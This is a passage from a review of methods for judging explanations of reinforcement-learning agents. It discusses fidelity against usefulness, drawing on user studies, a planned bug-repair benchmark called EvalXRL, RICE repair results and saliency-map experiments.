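- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each pill, and for each ghost eaten while it is blue.
- **Survive:** 0.5 points for each step alive.
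- **Lose a life:** −0.5 points for each step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

Participants saw a game state and an explanation of the agent's behaviour there, then chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. The researchers had set the rewards themselves, so they knew the right answer. They recruited 100 people online from North America and the UK. Everyone answered four questions with each of four explanations, which gives 400 answers per explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last two columns combine "confident" and "very confident" answers:

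| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar state during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Sentence giving the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

Only the video helped people with all four goals. Their accuracy ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for pills and ghosts. The forecast's advantage over guessing came mostly from the agent whose goal was to lose a life. People recognised that goal 50.5% of the time, probably because only that agent predicted negative rewards, and averaged about 30% on the other three. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

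Perfect action agreement is not enough to make an explanation useful for this task. The sentence giving the next action has 100% action agreement by construction, because it states what the agent will do in the state shown. Yet people who read it did little better than chance at identifying the goal, because a move to the left could serve any of the four goals. People who watched the video identified the goal almost twice as often, even though it showed a different state, possibly from a time when the agent played differently.

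If the researchers had asked what the agent would do next, the sentence would have scored close to 100%. The question they chose also favoured explanations that show the future, such as the video and the forecast, both of which Towers had helped to develop.

The results can't show whether an explanation has to be faithful to be useful. Towers and colleagues didn't measure the explanations' fidelity, or include a deliberately false explanation or a white-box model. They also had no control group that received no explanation. Gyevnar and Towers had suggested that a description of the next action could serve as this control, so 28.7% is a rough baseline.

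Participants were poor judges of how much the explanations had helped. With the next-action sentence, "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time. People rated their understanding of this explanation at 3.50 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.56 for the video. This supports *XRL-Bench*'s distrust of human opinion. Tests with people are still useful, though, because the accuracy of the same participants' answers showed how little the sentence helped.

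### Repairing a broken agent

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a more demanding test called EvalXRL. They would deliberately break an RL agent, give an AI coding agent one explanation method to help repair it, and measure how well the RL agent performs after the repair. The coding agent, a language model, could read the source code, run experiments, retrain the broken agent, and use the explanation method repeatedly to test hypotheses about the fault.

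EvalXRL is still only a design. Rachum and colleagues leave the first run to a later paper, so there are no results yet for any method. They plan to use bugs such as these:

| Task | Examples of planned bugs |
|---|---|
| Collecting treasure on a grid | Large and small treasures earn the same reward in training; the discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99 |
| Cooling a data centre | A temperature sensor reads 5°C too high; an agent trained on summer weather has to work in winter |
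| Controlling traffic lights | An agent trained on off-peak traffic has to handle the rush hour; the agent switches signals back and forth to raise throughput while queues grow |

The wrong discount factor makes the agent short-sighted. Suppose a small treasure worth 1 is one step away and a large one worth 10 is four steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are worth 0.99 and about 9.6 to the agent. With 0.3, they are worth 0.3 and about 0.08, so the agent takes the small one.

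The repair score is the share of the lost performance that the repair restores:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{healthy}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

P is the agent's performance on the task, and the main score is clipped to the range 0 to 1. Suppose the healthy agent earns 50 and the broken one 20. If the coding agent raises the broken agent's performance to 41 with an explanation method, the score is 0.7. If it reaches 35 using only the code, the broken agent's parameters and the environment, the baseline score is 0.5. The explanation method's contribution is the difference, 0.2. In another condition, the coding agent receives a plain description of the bug, which shows how hard the repair is once the cause is known.

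Rachum and colleagues expect different methods to help with different bugs. They also predict that at least one method will do worse than no explanation on at least one bug, because it will correctly identify a symptom but not the cause. For instance, an explanation might correctly show that the cooling agent relies heavily on its temperature sensor. The coding agent might then train the cooling agent to rely on the sensor less, when the sensor only needs recalibrating. If the prediction is right, that will be evidence against making fidelity the sole aim, because a faithful explanation will have made debugging worse.

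The baseline may be hard to beat, because a good coding agent could notice a discount factor of 0.3 by reading the code, which would leave an explanation little to add. A method that helps a language model may also not help a person, and Rachum and colleagues suggest interviewing about 12 people to compare the two.

The design has no separate measure of fidelity. One would be useful because the planned methods may later include VIPER's trees, and a surrogate tree that plays better than the broken agent could hide the bug. A low repair score alone wouldn't show whether the tree was unfaithful or the coding agent had failed to use it.

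### Earlier results on faults and repairs

People have used explanations to detect a faulty agent. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a study in which non-experts had to say which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. The flawed agent could not see its own ship's position. According to Rachum and colleagues, the share of people who identified it rose from 57% to 90% after they saw altered game states in which the agents would have acted differently. Guessing would give 50%. However, detecting a flaw is easier than fixing it, and most developers don't have a working agent for comparison.

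*RICE* tests repair without a person or a coding agent. It resumes an agent's training partly from the moments that an explanation marks as critical. In one experiment, the researchers kept the repair method the same and changed only how they chose those moments. These are the average rewards:

| Task | Before repair | Random moments | StateMask | *RICE*'s version of StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
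| Autonomous driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.1 | −20.0 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,024 | 2,132 | 2,136 | 2,139 |

The two versions of StateMask had similar fidelity in the replay test and led to similar repairs. This is consistent with fidelity being useful, but the versions are too alike to show how repairs change as fidelity falls. Random moments would have been a useful comparison, but the researchers did not report a fidelity score for them. On half-cheetah, random moments gave 94% of the improvement, so the explanation hardly mattered there.

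The researchers also acknowledge that a critical moment may be useless for repair, because an agent that already takes the best action there learns little from more practice. An explanation can therefore correctly identify the moments that matter without showing what needs fixing.

### Measuring fidelity and usefulness together

The most direct comparison comes from image classifiers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 1,150 participants. People studied images along with a classifier's answers and maps highlighting what had influenced those answers. They then predicted the classifier's answers on new images without any maps. Their score was their accuracy divided by that of people who had trained without maps, so a score above 1 means the maps helped.

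The best method scored 1.34 on a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. Scores on leaves ranged from 1.05 to 1.13. None of the six methods helped with two species of fox that the classifier often confused. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which parts of an image the classifier used but not what it detected there. Knowing that it used the ears doesn't help much if both species' ears look alike.

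In Colin and colleagues' study, fidelity scores did not predict which methods would help people, and the more faithful methods were, if anything, slightly less useful. But the study measured fidelity with a removal test, which can give a correct explanation a poor score, so the test, rather than fidelity itself, may explain this result.

They also showed some people maps that had nothing to do with the classifier, and concluded that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The scores only partly support this, since they were 0.95 for the dogs and 0.94 for the foxes but 1.02 for the leaves.

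In reinforcement learning, *xSRL* measured both the fidelity of its graphs and how well people used them. As well as answering questions about an agent, participants had to say which was safer, the agent with a safety mechanism or the one without. About 30 people saw the full graph for each mechanism:

| Safety mechanism | Actions matched | Error in risk | Questions answered correctly | Chose the safer agent |
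|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL | 34.3% | 33.2% | 81.1% | 70% |
| RRL-MF | 31.7% | 48.4% | 78.9% | 90% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% | 72.2% | 83% |

People answered more questions correctly where the graph's risk estimates were more accurate, but this pattern did not hold when they had to choose the safer agent. With only three agents, either result could be due to chance. Participants had also watched videos of the unprotected agent failing and the protected one succeeding, so they may not have needed the graph to choose.

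In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) explained the policy of a simulated self-driving car with the same content in four forms, as a decision tree, a program, a text and a simplified text. Each of 231 participants saw one form and predicted the car's actions in four scenes. The researchers estimated that people who saw the tree got about 1.3 more scenes right than people who saw the simplified text.

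Participants nevertheless rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. People who knew little computer science did relatively better with the simplified text, and one participant called the program "functionally useless". A fidelity score can't reflect any of these differences, because all four versions describe the same policy.

### How much fidelity is enough

These results favour treating fidelity as a requirement but not the only aim, and they don't show how much fidelity an explanation needs. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) proposes a "nutrition label" that would list an explanation's intended purpose, faithfulness, accuracy, interpretability and elaborateness. Its example is a method that is faithful 85% of the time. A traffic engineer using such a method would also need to know whether its explanations are faithful during rush hour.

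How much fidelity an explanation needs also depends on the question. People could answer most questions about *xSRL*'s protected agents from graphs that matched only about a third of the agents' actions, whereas Farooq and Iqbal's trees would have needed near-perfect agreement to give a useful bound on collisions.

Neither the goal study nor the planned bug study can show what level of fidelity is right for its task, because neither varies fidelity while keeping everything else the same. The researchers could extend EvalXRL to do this by giving the coding agent several trees of equal size for the same broken agent, with progressively more leaves altered so that action agreement falls from 95% to 85% to 75%. If the repair score fell at every step, higher fidelity would be worth pursuing throughout that range. If the score held steady down to 85% and then dropped, that would be evidence of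 a threshold. If even the most faithful tree did no better than the baseline without explanations, making it more faithful would probably be the wrong first step.
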